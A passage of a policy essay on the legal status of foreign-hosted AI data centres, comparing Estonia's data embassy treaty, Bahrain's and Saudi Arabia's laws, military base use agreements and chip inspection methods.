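- Equipment (Article 5): Estonia's equipment and software licences have immunity from "every form of legal process".
- Data (Article 6): The data count as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.
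- Use (Article 7): Nobody may use the premises in a way that conflicts with the treaty's purpose or with international law.
- Disputes (Article 8): If negotiation fails, three arbitrators give a final and binding decision. Each state appoints one, and those two choose a third from another country. If the seats are still empty three months after the request, either state can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill them.
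- Termination (Article 10): Either state can leave with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can collect them.

The last provision would matter if an invader overthrew Estonia's government. Few other host-country agreements address what happens if the other party disappears.

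The emergency exception covers only urgent dangers to safety, so a criminal investigation or a political quarrel would not justify entry. But the official seeking entry decides whether there is an emergency, and can go in without waiting for an answer from Estonia. If the official abused that power, the arbitrators might not be appointed until months later.

Luxembourg has good reasons to honour the treaty, which its Chamber of Deputies approved by 58 votes to 2. According to the Chamber, the government wants the country to be a "centre of digital trust". Raiding its first foreign government client, Estonia, would damage that plan. Both countries are also in the European Union, so they share courts and a body of law. Nighat argues that many states now interested in data embassies lack this legal support, and describes data embassies as a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control.

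The treaty would need major changes before it could protect an AI data centre. Estonia owns the equipment in Luxembourg, whereas private companies own most AI chips. According to Luxembourg's parliamentary report, an online attack was fairly unlikely because the site would have no connection to the internet. An AI site that serves customers needs a constant internet connection, and much of it runs through the host state's networks.

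Luxembourg knows roughly what is on Estonia's servers, and land registers are harmless to it, but the host of an AI data centre may not know what customers are doing with the chips. If the host gave up the right to enter and search, it would protect the model weights from its officials but lose a way to investigate misuse. Inviolability therefore helps oversight only if someone else, such as the home state or an independent inspector, can inspect the data centre.

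### Who is at the door

Physical control can matter more than legal rights. In August 2004, a US Marine Corps helicopter from the Futenma air station in Okinawa crashed into a building at Okinawa International University, outside the base. Under the US agreement with Japan, as under NATO's, a visiting force may police its own premises but needs an arrangement with the local authorities to police anywhere else. The marines nevertheless closed off the crash site and kept the Okinawan police away from the wreckage until the marines had removed it.

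The American side could cite an agreed minute to the main agreement, in which Japan had promised that it would not normally search or seize American military property anywhere without consent. The two texts supported different conclusions, and the marines were already at the site. In 2005 the governments adopted guidelines for controlling future crash sites jointly.

The host country has the advantage at a commercial data centre. Any guards the operator employs have no police powers and usually answer to local law themselves. If armed police arrive in breach of a treaty, the guards can call for legal help but can do little to keep the police out.

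### Bahrain's cloud law

A host state can also offer protection through its own legislation, without negotiating a treaty with each foreign government. Bahrain did this with *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Ministry of Legal Affairs, 2018). The decree gives the courts and authorities of a foreign customer's home country exclusive jurisdiction over content the customer stores in a designated Bahraini data centre. They can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve that content, and Bahraini authorities must enforce a final order on request.

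The decree defines "customer content" broadly enough to cover model weights. The term includes software and data customers or their users send to the provider, and "any computational results" they derive from the service. Weights a developer uploads should count as data or software, and weights it trains in Bahrain should count as results.

Other parts of the definitions could exclude an AI site. The provider must offer cloud services "to the public", which may not describe a data centre that one developer has rented in full. The customer must be an entity under foreign law, so a developer that signs the contract through a Bahraini subsidiary could lose the protection. The decree also does not mention staff, chips or the right to enter the building.

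Bahrain keeps two useful powers. The government can see foreign orders, because a provider that receives one must inform the Attorney General and supply a copy. The cabinet also decides which countries and data centres the law covers, and it can remove any of them by regulation, though the protection continues for 120 days after removal.

Because of this cabinet power, the law had no effect at first. After it was enacted, Fawcett, Jhala and Osman found in *Diplomatic immunity for data* that the cabinet had not yet designated any country or data centre. Bahrain has since made some use of the idea. ComplexDiscovery gives Switzerland as an example of a country whose law can apply, subject to approval of each provider. Bahrain also decided to grant Saudi Arabia sovereignty over subscriber data that Saudi companies hold in Bahraini cloud centres, according to The Daily Tribune's *Saudi Arabia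 given sovereignty over subscriber data*.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law

Saudi Arabia proposed a wider scheme, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025, but it is still not in force. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as a draft, and Nighat still called it a draft in August 2026. It would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

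Despite the name, the draft is about data centres and does not regulate AI. It would create three kinds of "hub", each of which could be a whole data centre or a separate part of one:

- A private hub would hold a foreign government's data and services for that government's sole use. The foreign government would run it under its own law, after signing a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub would hold the data and services of a private operator and its subscribers. It would also need a bilateral agreement, and the foreign government would have to ensure that the operator complied with the relevant laws.
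- A virtual hub would belong to a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia. The law and courts of a customer's home country would govern that customer's content, much as in Bahrain, without necessarily requiring a bilateral agreement.

The private hub offers the most protection. Unlike Estonia's treaty, it could include immunities for staff, but the bilateral agreement would settle their extent (Pinsent Masons, *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*). Saudi officials could enter only for critical threats such as fire or "national emergencies" (O'Connell, 2025, *KSA*). If the final text is that broad, the exception is much larger than Luxembourg's, because a government can often decide for itself whether there is a national emergency.

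A commercial AI site would fit better as an extended hub, but lawyers and journalists have given different accounts of its legal position. Reed Smith says the foreign country's law would apply. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, reports that the operator would run the hub in compliance with Saudi law while the foreign country oversaw its own rules for the data. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) says operators would remain under Saudi law outside the hub unless exempted. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on immunities for extended hubs unclear. A company should not rely on these readings until the bilateral agreement settles the matter.

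In virtual hubs, Saudi authorities would keep the right to "take action" if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing some content could harm the kingdom or another state. The Council of Ministers could end an arrangement for any of the three kinds of hub to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Customers of a virtual hub would then have at least 120 days to move, according to Pinsent Masons. For private and extended hubs, the bilateral agreement would set the period, according to Al Tamimi & Company.

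The 120 days in the Bahraini and Saudi texts, about a sixth of Estonia's 24 months, should be enough time to move model weights but not a data centre.

A Bloomberg report, as summarised by EnterpriseAM, suggested that data embassies under the draft could let the United States control its computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep advanced military AI from reaching China through Saudi companies. An extended hub might allow this if a bilateral agreement applied American rules on customers to a Saudi site. But Saudi ministers could cancel that agreement on grounds as broad as "sovereignty", so American officials would still need their power over chip exports.

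Other governments are considering similar arrangements. India and the UAE are exploring data embassies on each other's territory as part of a partnership on AI computing, according to EnterpriseAM's *How it works*. Bahrain signed a memorandum on data sovereignty with Cyprus in January 2026, according to *Bahrain and Cyprus sign Data Sovereignty initiative* (2026) from Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority.

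### How the home state reaches data through the operator

The home state can give orders to its own companies without the host's permission. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not reach data abroad. In March 2018 Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, which requires cloud and communications providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

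Whether an American warrant covers the data depends on whether the company can access it, regardless of who owns the building. At the invented site, the operator's head office can probably copy files from the servers, and if so, an American warrant could require it to hand them over. If the host-state company ran the machines itself and an American company had only sold it the chips, as in Nvidia's deal with Humain, there might be no American provider to serve with the warrant. The local company could then be ordered to produce the data only if an American court had jurisdiction over it for some other reason.

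Congress did not add a duty to decrypt, so an operator that lacks the developer's keys can give investigators only encrypted files. Investigators would have to seek the keys from the developer, which at the hypothetical site is also an American company.

The Act could help prosecutors find out who had used the chips for a suspected crime. It does not let officials look through records without the legal process that American law requires, or give anyone a right to enter the site or switch off the machines.

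### When two states give opposite orders

An operator can face an American order to disclose data and a host-state law that forbids it. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court to cancel or change the order, but only if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and if disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The first such agreements were with the United Kingdom and Australia. In deciding, the court weighs the interests of both governments, among other factors.

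If the host state has no such agreement, the provider must rely on comity, the general practice of respecting other countries' laws. Judges consider similar factors but have wide discretion, and a foreign prohibition does not automatically excuse the company. In the early 1980s a grand jury in Florida demanded records from the Bank of Nova Scotia's branch in the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted their release. An American court fined the bank $25,000 a day for delay, and in 1984 an appeals court upheld fines totaling $1.825 million.

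A company that cannot obey both countries' laws has to choose which to break. An American operator will usually obey US law because it has more to lose in the United States. The host state can respond by fining the company, revoking its local licence or charging local staff, who may have had no part in the decision.

Host statutes can prevent some of these conflicts by accepting the foreign order in advance. If the customer in Bahrain is American, both Bahraini and American law let an American court demand the data. But Bahrain's decree requires the provider to give the Attorney General a copy of the order. If an American judge has forbidden the provider to tell anyone about the order, as American law allows, the provider has to disobey one of the two governments, even though both let the court demand the data.

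Bahraini and American law can also conflict because the Bahraini rule depends on where the customer is based, while the American rule depends on who controls the data. Suppose a German company rents computing from an American operator in Bahrain, and Bahrain's cabinet has designated Germany. Bahraini law gives German courts exclusive jurisdiction over the content, but an American court can still order the operator to produce it under the CLOUD Act. An agreement between the United States and Bahrain would not fully solve this, since Germany would not be a party.

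### A warrant for the invented site's servers

Suppose a prosecutor in the host state who is investigating a fraud believes the suspects used the AI developer's model. A judge issues a warrant for ten servers at the invented site. Their drives hold records of the suspects' requests and a copy of the model weights.

| Legal model | Does the warrant reach the servers? |
|---|---|
| No special agreement | Yes. Police can enter and take the servers |
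| NATO-style status for the staff | Yes. It governs trials of staff, not searches of a company's building |
| Estonia's treaty as written | Yes. The other state owns neither the servers nor the data |
| Estonia's treaty, extended to private property | No |
| Bahrain's law, if the site and the home state are on the cabinet's list | Not the content. The hardware is uncertain |
| Saudi private hub | The site cannot qualify, since a company uses it instead of a foreign government |
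| Saudi extended hub | Depends on the bilateral agreement |
| Saudi virtual hub | Not the content, unless Saudi authorities "take action" |

An extended version of Estonia's treaty would block the warrant most clearly, but because a local company owns the hypothetical site, the host state would have to put a domestic company's building beyond the reach of its own courts. Workers with injury claims and creditors with unpaid bills could lose legal remedies unless the treaty made exceptions for them. A narrower version could protect only the model weights and the machines that store them.

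Under Bahrain's approach, it would be unclear whether the police could seize the drives. The decree gives the home state jurisdiction over the data but does not exempt the drives from seizure, and taking a drive means taking the data on it. The suspects' requests count as the developer's content, because the definition includes whatever a customer's users send to the provider. If the suspects were Bahraini, a Bahraini prosecutor would need an American court's help to read what they had typed into a computer in Bahrain. A host government might accept this for foreigners' bank records but object when its own citizens were the suspects or victims.

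Under Saudi Arabia's draft law, officials could argue that a serious fraud harmed the kingdom and invoke the power to "take action" in a virtual hub. Fraud alone would probably not justify emergency entry to an extended hub, even if the agreement gave that hub the same protection as a private one. The draft law is not in force, so none of these limits currently protects a site in Saudi Arabia.

Whichever model applied, police who ignored it could copy the drives before any court or tribunal met. Encryption would give more immediate protection, because the operator's head office could withdraw the keys as soon as the police arrived, leaving the drives unreadable. Local prosecutors might then charge the technicians on site with obstruction. Of the models in the table, only the Saudi hubs that depend on a bilateral agreement raise the possibility of immunity for staff.

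The two states could make the host state less likely to raid the site by agreeing on a faster way to obtain evidence. The home state could promise that the operator would hand over the suspects' records within, say, ten days of a valid request from the host state's courts. The operator would copy the relevant records but not the model weights. The host state's prosecutor would then have the necessary evidence, so if the host state still insisted on taking the servers, the home state would have reason to suspect that it wanted something else.

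## Who may use the site, and for what

Immunity from search protects a data centre whatever its computers are doing, so a host state that grants it needs another way to limit their use. Military agreements usually treat presence and use as separate rights, so a foreign party may be allowed to keep people and equipment in the host state without being allowed to carry out particular activities there. For example, a government can let foreign bombers be stationed at its air base but forbid bombing missions from it.

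Agreements limit use in four main ways:

- Permitted purposes: The agreement lists what the foreign party may do.
- Prior consent: The foreign party must ask before each operation of a certain kind, and the host can refuse.
- Consultation: The two governments must discuss an operation beforehand, but the host may have no veto.
- Notice: The foreign party only has to tell the host.

A list of permitted purposes saves both sides from constant requests, but they may later disagree about whether an operation fits the list. Requiring the host's prior consent to each operation lets the host judge the actual case, though it may then share responsibility for what it approves.

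### What the US-Spanish agreement allows

American forces use two bases in southern Spain: Rota, a naval base with an airfield, and Morón, an air base. Under pacts from 1953, during Franco's dictatorship, the United States ran some Spanish bases almost as enclaves, according to *Spain's 'no' to Trump protects Spanish sovereignty and NATO* (López Plana, 2026). The current defence agreement, from 1988, puts the bases under Spanish command, but an American officer commands the American forces and the premises that only they use (*Convenio entre el Reino de España y los Estados Unidos de América*, in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, 1989).

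The agreement combines all four kinds of limit. The table includes changes the two governments made in 2002, as set out in BOE's *Protocolo de enmienda del Convenio de Cooperación para la defensa* (2003).

| American activity | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Flights by aircraft stationed in Spain, for the agreement's purposes | Compliance with Spanish air traffic rules |
| Logistics flights by other aircraft, with no dangerous goods, VIPs or anything "controversial" for Spain aboard | A general permission, which a joint committee gives each quarter |
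| Other flights | A request 48 hours ahead |
| Keeping weapons at a facility | A yearly report of types and quantities to the Spanish base commander |
| A significant change in a facility's purpose, or major new equipment | Spanish authorisation |
| Bringing in nuclear weapons | The Spanish government's agreement |
| Using the bases in response to a threat or attack | Urgent consultations and mutual agreement, without limiting either state's right of immediate self-defence |
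| Any use beyond the agreement's purposes | The Spanish government's prior authorisation |

The last row depends on what those purposes are. Article 2 describes them only as goals within the agreement's "bilateral or multilateral" scope, and Article 1 ties the cooperation to NATO and to the principles in the preamble, including those of the UN Charter. If the two sides disagree about a particular flight, the question goes to the joint committee.

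### Spain refuses to let its bases support a war

American aircraft used both bases while the United States built up its forces for the war with Iran, according to The Aviationist, a military aviation news site. On 2 March 2026, after the first strikes, Spain's foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, said that Spain would not allow the bases to be used for attacks on Iran, or for anything outside the agreement or contrary to the UN Charter.

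By then, 15 American aircraft had left, according to flight-tracking data in Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026). Nine tankers, which refuel other planes in the air, flew from Morón towards Germany, and six aircraft left Rota. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, said that the aircraft, mostly tankers, had been permanently stationed in Spain. They could normally fly without asking permission, so Spain objected to the purpose of their flights.

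The next day, President Trump said that the United States would end all trade with Spain. He also said of the bases that "we could just fly in and use it", according to *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (Hussein and Naishadham, 2026). It was unclear how he could cut off trade with one member of the European Union, which negotiates trade deals as a bloc. On 4 March the White House said that Spain had agreed to cooperate with the American military, which Spain denied, according to Chatham House's *Sánchez’s principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz’s silence* (2026). The same commentary noted that Amazon had just announced €33.7 billion of investment in Spanish data centres, and suggested that the American government could start its retaliation there.

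Spain maintained its refusal. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that his government had rejected every flight plan connected with operations in Iran, including those for refuelling aircraft. On 30 March Robles confirmed that the ban covered Spanish airspace as well as the bases. The Aviationist reported that the only exception was for aircraft in an emergency.

Trump again ordered a halt to trade with Spain in July. Trade had continued normally after his first threat, according to Reuters' *Trump Orders Halt to US Trade With Spain Over NATO Spending, Iran* (2026). American officials said they would now draw up a list of Spanish products for a possible embargo.

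The two governments could quarrel bitterly over one use of the bases and still agree on others, and the American presence grew in the meantime. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States is expanding its capacity for B-52 bombers at Morón. In October a sixth American destroyer arrived at Rota with more than 300 crew (Landeta, 2026, *USS John Basilone arrives in Cadiz*). Spain's defence minister attended the welcome, and *La ministra de Defensa asiste en Rota a la bienvenida del buque* (Ministerio de Defensa, 2026) describes the ship as completing the expansion of NATO's missile shield.

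### Why the refusal held

Jordi Calvo, a researcher at the Centre Delàs peace research institute in Barcelona, said in Ara's *What can the United States do at the Rota base?* (2026) that the agreement supported the Spanish government's reading. But Spain had little ability to stop the Americans by force. Pol Molas, president of the Society for Military Studies, told the newspaper that Spanish military police would not intervene on the runways.

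The United States also had other bases. It had reportedly considered Morón for its bombers, but sent them to RAF Fairford in England instead. This added many hours to each flight, according to The Aviationist, but the missions went ahead. Calvo said that Trump did not force the issue because he did not need to. If Morón had been the only usable base in Europe, the same clause might have failed.

Spanish politicians also had strong reasons to refuse. López Plana argues that no Spanish prime minister could politically survive televised images of B-52s leaving Andalusia to fight in the Gulf. He adds that Iran might have attacked bases that took part.

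The refusal controlled where the United States launched its attacks from but could not prevent them. B-2 bombers flying from Missouri passed through the Strait of Gibraltar in contact with Spanish air traffic controllers, because international law protects passage through the strait.

Spain also had trouble telling permitted flights from forbidden ones. On 4 March an American C-17 transport plane landed at Rota and left a few hours later for Sicily. Anyone could track it online, but the Spanish defence ministry would not disclose its final destination. C-17s fly to the Middle East daily even in peacetime. Calvo suggested that in a serious case the Americans might choose not to tell Spain what they were doing, and Spain might choose not to ask.

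### Britain says no, then yes with conditions

Britain also refused at first. In February 2026 it had not agreed to let the United States strike Iran from Fairford or Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, according to *UK has not agreed to let US strike Iran from British bases*, a Sky News report carried by Vibe 107.6. The Times reported that Trump had responded by withdrawing his support for a British deal to hand the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, to Mauritius.

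On 1 March, after Iran had attacked several Gulf states, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, allowed American forces to use the bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose": destroying Iranian missiles in their storage depots or at their launchers (Starmer, *PM statement on Iran*, 2026). They could not, for example, fly from England to kill Iranian leaders. British defence officials said that the two countries had a long-standing process for identifying targets for specific flights (The Irish Times, *Starmer’s cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment*, 2026).

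The permission limited both what American forces could hit and why. The limit on targets was fairly easy to apply, since planners can tell a missile launcher from a government office, but the limit on reasons was much harder. Britain's attorney general said the bases were only for strikes on missile facilities that Iran was using against countries not previously involved in the war. According to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026), this ruled out strikes to protect Israel or American forces. But Iran could fire at Israel, an American base and a Gulf city from the same site. The commentary doubted that anyone could sort the sites by what Iran was firing at, or that American pilots would accept a rule against protecting their own side.

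Drone Wars' *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing from a British campaign group, likewise argued that Britain would struggle to keep the operations within its "defensive" limits. An airpower researcher quoted in RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026) thought the limits might at least keep the number of flights modest.

Britain soon loosened the limits, and on 20 March it extended the permission to missile sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. In an April written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2026), a defence minister said that Britain considers requests case by case, based on the "nature and purpose" of the activity. He declined to discuss the foreign operations,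 for security reasons. Case-by-case consent gave the British government flexibility, but the public had little way to check whether the Americans were keeping to the terms.

### Turkey's parliament votes

A government's consent may not be enough. In early 2003 the United States wanted to send up to 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north. American forces had used Turkey's Incirlik air base for decades, but the Turkish constitution requires parliament to approve the stationing of foreign troops. The government asked for approval, and on 1 March deputies voted 264 to 250 in favour, with 19 abstentions. The motion still failed because it needed a majority of the 533 deputies present, or 267 votes.

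The United States sent ships carrying an army division's equipment to the Turkish coast before Turkey had approved the deployment, and the ships later had to sail to Kuwait. A developer that installs chips before the host state has approved their use takes a similar risk. An agreement should therefore name the body that gives consent and require its decision before the expensive equipment arrives.

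### Full knowledge and concurrence at Pine Gap

Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, is a ground station for American intelligence satellites. It resembles a data centre more closely than an air base does, because computers and analysts there process the signals that the satellites collect. Visitors to the area can see the white domes over its antennas but cannot tell whose communications it is processing.

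Australia requires such facilities to operate with its "full knowledge and concurrence". Stephen Smith, then defence minister, explained the terms to parliament in 2013. Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail any capability or activity on its territory. Concurrence means that it approves the presence of a capability or function there in support of goals the two countries share. Smith said that it did not mean approving every activity or task.

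Joint staffing supports the claim to full knowledge. Australians fill about half the jobs at Pine Gap, including the post of deputy chief. Spain's agreement with the United States similarly lets Spain place staff alongside Americans at facilities that collect intelligence, and it requires the Americans to share information of interest to Spain, according to BOE.

During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the United States put its forces on higher alert, including at facilities in Australia, without first telling the Australian government. Joint staffing makes such a surprise less likely, but Australian staff can report only what their security clearances allow them to see.

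Critics object that general concurrence leaves Australia responsible for operations it never considered. Malcolm Fraser, a former prime minister, argued in 2014 that intelligence from Pine Gap was helping American drones kill people in countries with which Australia was not at war, and that Australians could be complicit. Ministers can't practically approve every task at a station that works around the clock, but Fraser's objection is sound for the gravest tasks, since a government could give general approval for routine work and keep a veto over support for lethal strikes. Spain's agreement makes a similar distinction between ordinary flights and uses beyond the agreement's purposes.

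### Use clauses for a data centre

The published Gulf terms mostly protect American interests, but a host state may want computing for its own universities and companies, or a veto over work that could make it a military target. An agreement for the hypothetical site could include seven clauses on use. The table shows who would be best placed to notice a breach of each.

| Clause | Who could notice a breach | How someone could hide it |
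|---|---|---|
| Only approved customers may use the site | Operator | An approved customer rents its capacity to someone else |
| The operator must check customers' identities | Home-state officials or an auditor with access to the records | The operator accepts false papers without asking questions |
| No remote access for companies from named countries | Operator | The company uses a foreign subsidiary or a front company |
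| No barred workloads, such as cyberattacks | Developer, and sometimes the operator | The user describes the work as legitimate research |
| A reserved share of the computing for the host | Host state, as the customer | The operator supplies older or slower chips |
| Separate consent for military use | Operator and developer | A military buys the service through a contractor |
| Separate consent for training frontier models (the most capable ones) | Developer, and the operator from the size of the job | The developer splits the training among several sites |

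The host could notice a breach of only one of these clauses without help. A host government cannot see a training run begin the way Spain's ministers could see tankers leave Morón. Electricity use shows that the computers are busy, but not who is using them or why. For most of the clauses, the host depends on the operator to report breaches, including some that the operator committed or profited from.

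#### Customers and remote access

Rules on customers are probably the easiest to enforce, since the operator controls the accounts. To be useful, an identity check has to establish who owns and controls the customer, as well as its name and address. It also has to continue after the account opens, because a customer can change owners or start renting out its capacity.

Blocking connections from particular countries would be a weak rule by itself. A company in a barred country could connect through a rented server elsewhere, while an honest customer might lose access on a business trip. A better rule would depend on who controls the customer and who benefits from the work. The operator's contract should contain the rule too, in case the United States again lifts its limits on Chinese remote access.

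The host could help by opening its company register to the operator and punishing the use of front companies. It has less reason to do so if the rule protects only the home state. The agreement would be more stable if the same checks also kept out customers the host wants to exclude.

#### Barred workloads

Bans on particular kinds of work raise the same problem that Britain had with "defensive" strikes. An AI model can search software for flaws so that the software's owner can repair them or so that an attacker can exploit them. The computation may be almost identical in both cases. An operator that sees only encrypted data and busy processors cannot tell the difference, and technical checks on workloads can only partly solve the problem.

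The developer can see more of what customers are doing when they use its model, because it can examine their requests. If customers rent the processors directly and run their own models, there may be nobody else who can see what they are doing. An agreement could therefore limit direct rental to a shorter list of trusted customers. It could also base some bans on what the operator can observe, such as the customer's identity or the number of processors in use, and require a written declaration of purpose for the rest. A false declaration would not stop the misuse, but it would make a breach easier to prove later.

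#### The host's reserved share

The host can test a reserved share by trying to use it. If the share at the hypothetical site is 10%, the host should be able to run work on 3,500 of the 35,000 processors. The agreement needs to specify the generation of processors, the hours of availability and what happens during repairs. Otherwise the operator could meet the 10% with its oldest processors.

Spain's agreement sets a useful precedent in its rules for a fuel pipeline between Rota and Zaragoza. The two countries' armed forces have equal priority in moving their fuel, ahead of commercial users. A similar rule at a data centre would prevent the operator from treating the host as its lowest-priority customer.

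Reserving a share of the compute for the host also requires the home state to trust the host. The host's agencies could use that share for surveillance or weapons research, and the home state would not have a clear view of how it was used. The operator should apply the same customer checks and bans to the host's share, but it may hesitate to refuse a government ministry because a local company owns the building and the host issues its permits.

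#### Military use

A host may want a veto over military use, even by an allied customer, partly because it fears being attacked. It may also face a legal risk. Chatham House notes that under the UN's definition of aggression, a state must not let another state use territory it has placed at that state's disposal to commit aggression against a third. It is unclear whether this would cover computing at a privately run data centre.

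A ban on all military customers would be simple but broad, since armed forces also use cloud services for payroll and medical records. A narrower clause could permit administrative work and require the host's consent for intelligence, targeting and other combat support. But this clause would again involve judging purposes, which is difficult, and it would lead to disputes over general-purpose models, because soldiers and civilians can use the same model on the same processors.

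#### Frontier training

Training is easier to define, because an agreement can set a threshold for the amount of computation. Suppose each of the 35,000 processors performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a realistic round number for a recent chip in training. Together they would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a day and take about 33 days to reach 10²⁶, the threshold for a frontier model in a 2025 California law.

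A job of that size is hard to hide from the operator, which would see most of the site working for one customer for a month. But if the developer split the training equally between this site and another, neither would cross the threshold. The clause should therefore count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it happens, and require the developer to declare the total. The threshold also needs regular review, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

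Consent would mean more if the host could refuse before training started. Spain's 48 hours may be enough to assess a flight, but assessing a new model could take weeks. Long delays would push developers to train elsewhere, just as the bombers went to Fairford. The host would keep the work off its territory, but it would lose the revenue and have no say over the model.

#### Routine permission and joint staff

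The two states could combine Spain's system of permissions with Pine Gap's joint staffing. Approved customers would do ordinary work under a general permission that a joint committee renews every quarter. Military operations and frontier training would need specific consent. A large increase in the number or power of the chips would also need specific consent, much as the United States needs Spanish authorisation for major new equipment at its facilities in Spain.

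The operator would employ several host-state citizens, cleared by both governments, in the teams that approve accounts and schedule large jobs. They could see customers' names, the number of processors in use and the length of each job, so the host would no longer have to rely entirely on the operator's reports. They would not have access to the model weights, which would limit the risk of theft.

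These employees would still depend on the operator for their pay, and most operators would make them sign confidentiality agreements. The host-country agreement should therefore give them a right to report suspected breaches to both governments and protect them from dismissal for doing so. If they did report a breach, the host would need a proportionate response. Cutting off the electricity, as Turkey did at Incirlik in 2016, would stop every customer's work as well as the forbidden job. The committee could instead suspend the offending customer's account, if the agreement required the operator to carry out the committee's decisions.

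## Inspecting the chips and the workloads

Host-state employees on the operator's teams would see only what the operator's systems record. Inspectors can check those records against evidence harder for the operator to alter, such as a hardware count. Inspectors may be trying to answer three questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for the others.

| Question | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
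|---|---|---|
| Are the chips still there? | Serial numbers, seals, cameras, location signals | The owner may bring chips back for the visit and remove them afterwards |
| Who is using them? | Account records, contracts, payments, company registers | The named customer may be a front for someone else |
| What are they computing? | Usage logs, signed evidence of the software, repeat runs of sample jobs | Permitted and forbidden work can look almost identical |

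Governments have the most practice with the question of whether the chips are still there.

### How American end-use checks work

In an end-use check, American officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as declared. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, the two kinds are pre-licence checks, made before BIS approves a sale, and post-shipment verifications, made after the goods arrive. At a data centre, an officer on a post-shipment visit could compare the serial numbers in the exporter's records with those on the machines in the racks.

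These officers have no police powers abroad. A buyer can promise to admit them as a condition of its licence, but its government can still refuse to allow an inspection on its territory. In China, the commerce ministry schedules the visits and sends its own staff to accompany the officers, and it used to delay many visits.

In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy that if a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, BIS would start adding the company to its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using licence exceptions to supply it. After another 60 days of delay, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, 31 of them in China for failing to schedule timely checks, according to Senate testimony by Kurland (2024), a senior export enforcement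 official. The policy also led to some visits, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese parties off the list after verifying them.

A deadline backed by a penalty can get inspectors access, at least when the host government wants its companies to keep buying American goods. But the penalty falls on the company even if its government caused the delay, and affects only future purchases.

BIS also has few people to send. Its officers carried out over 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, according to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki. These covered every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to chemicals. BIS had 25 export control officers abroad when it submitted its 2027 budget request, and it asked for money to raise the number to over 65, according to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq. If 25 officers had done all the 2024 checks, each would have made about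 one a week. BIS wants to raise its total budget from $235 million to $450 million, Mondaq also reports, but Congress has to approve the increase.

### How nuclear inspections differ

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements that the host states have signed in advance. Its standard agreement with states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons works roughly as follows:

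- Declarations: The state declares its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities, and keeps accounts of every significant change.
- Routine inspections: Inspectors compare the accounts with the material, which they count, weigh and sample. They give 24 hours' notice for sites with the most sensitive material and a week for others, and may make some visits unannounced.
- Seals and cameras: Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved the material.
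- Special inspections: If the agency thinks that the state's information is inadequate, it can ask to see more, including places the state has not declared. It must consult the state first.

Inspectors cannot force their way in. If a state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

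The agency used this procedure with North Korea in 1993. Inspectors had found that the country's declared plutonium did not match their samples, and in February the agency asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which adopted a resolution in May asking it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. Nobody made North Korea open the sites, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, 13 years after the agency asked for the inspection.

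*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar agency for AI. Countries that did not comply with its safeguards would be unable to import the most advanced chips. The proposal includes random audits, records of every change of ownership, and a registry that gives each chip a unique identity. Belfield argues that chips are in one respect easier to track than nuclear goods, because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies. Each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

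That concentration would let inspectors check a host's declaration against the manufacturer's sales records. Seals are less useful for chips than for stored uranium, because technicians need to open racks for repairs. Uranium also carries physical evidence of its level of enrichment, whereas a processor looks the same whether it has spent a month on medical research or on designing cyberattacks.

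### Counting the chips at the invented site

Suppose someone has removed 350 of the 35,000 processors at the invented site, or 1%. If an inspector picks one serial number at random from the full list, there is a 99% chance that the chip is there. The chance that 300 randomly picked chips are all there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By checking 300 chips, less than 1% of the total, the inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

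Smaller thefts are much harder to catch. If only 35 chips are missing, an inspector checking the same number of chips has about a 26% chance of finding a gap, and would need to check about 2,900 to bring that chance back to 95%.

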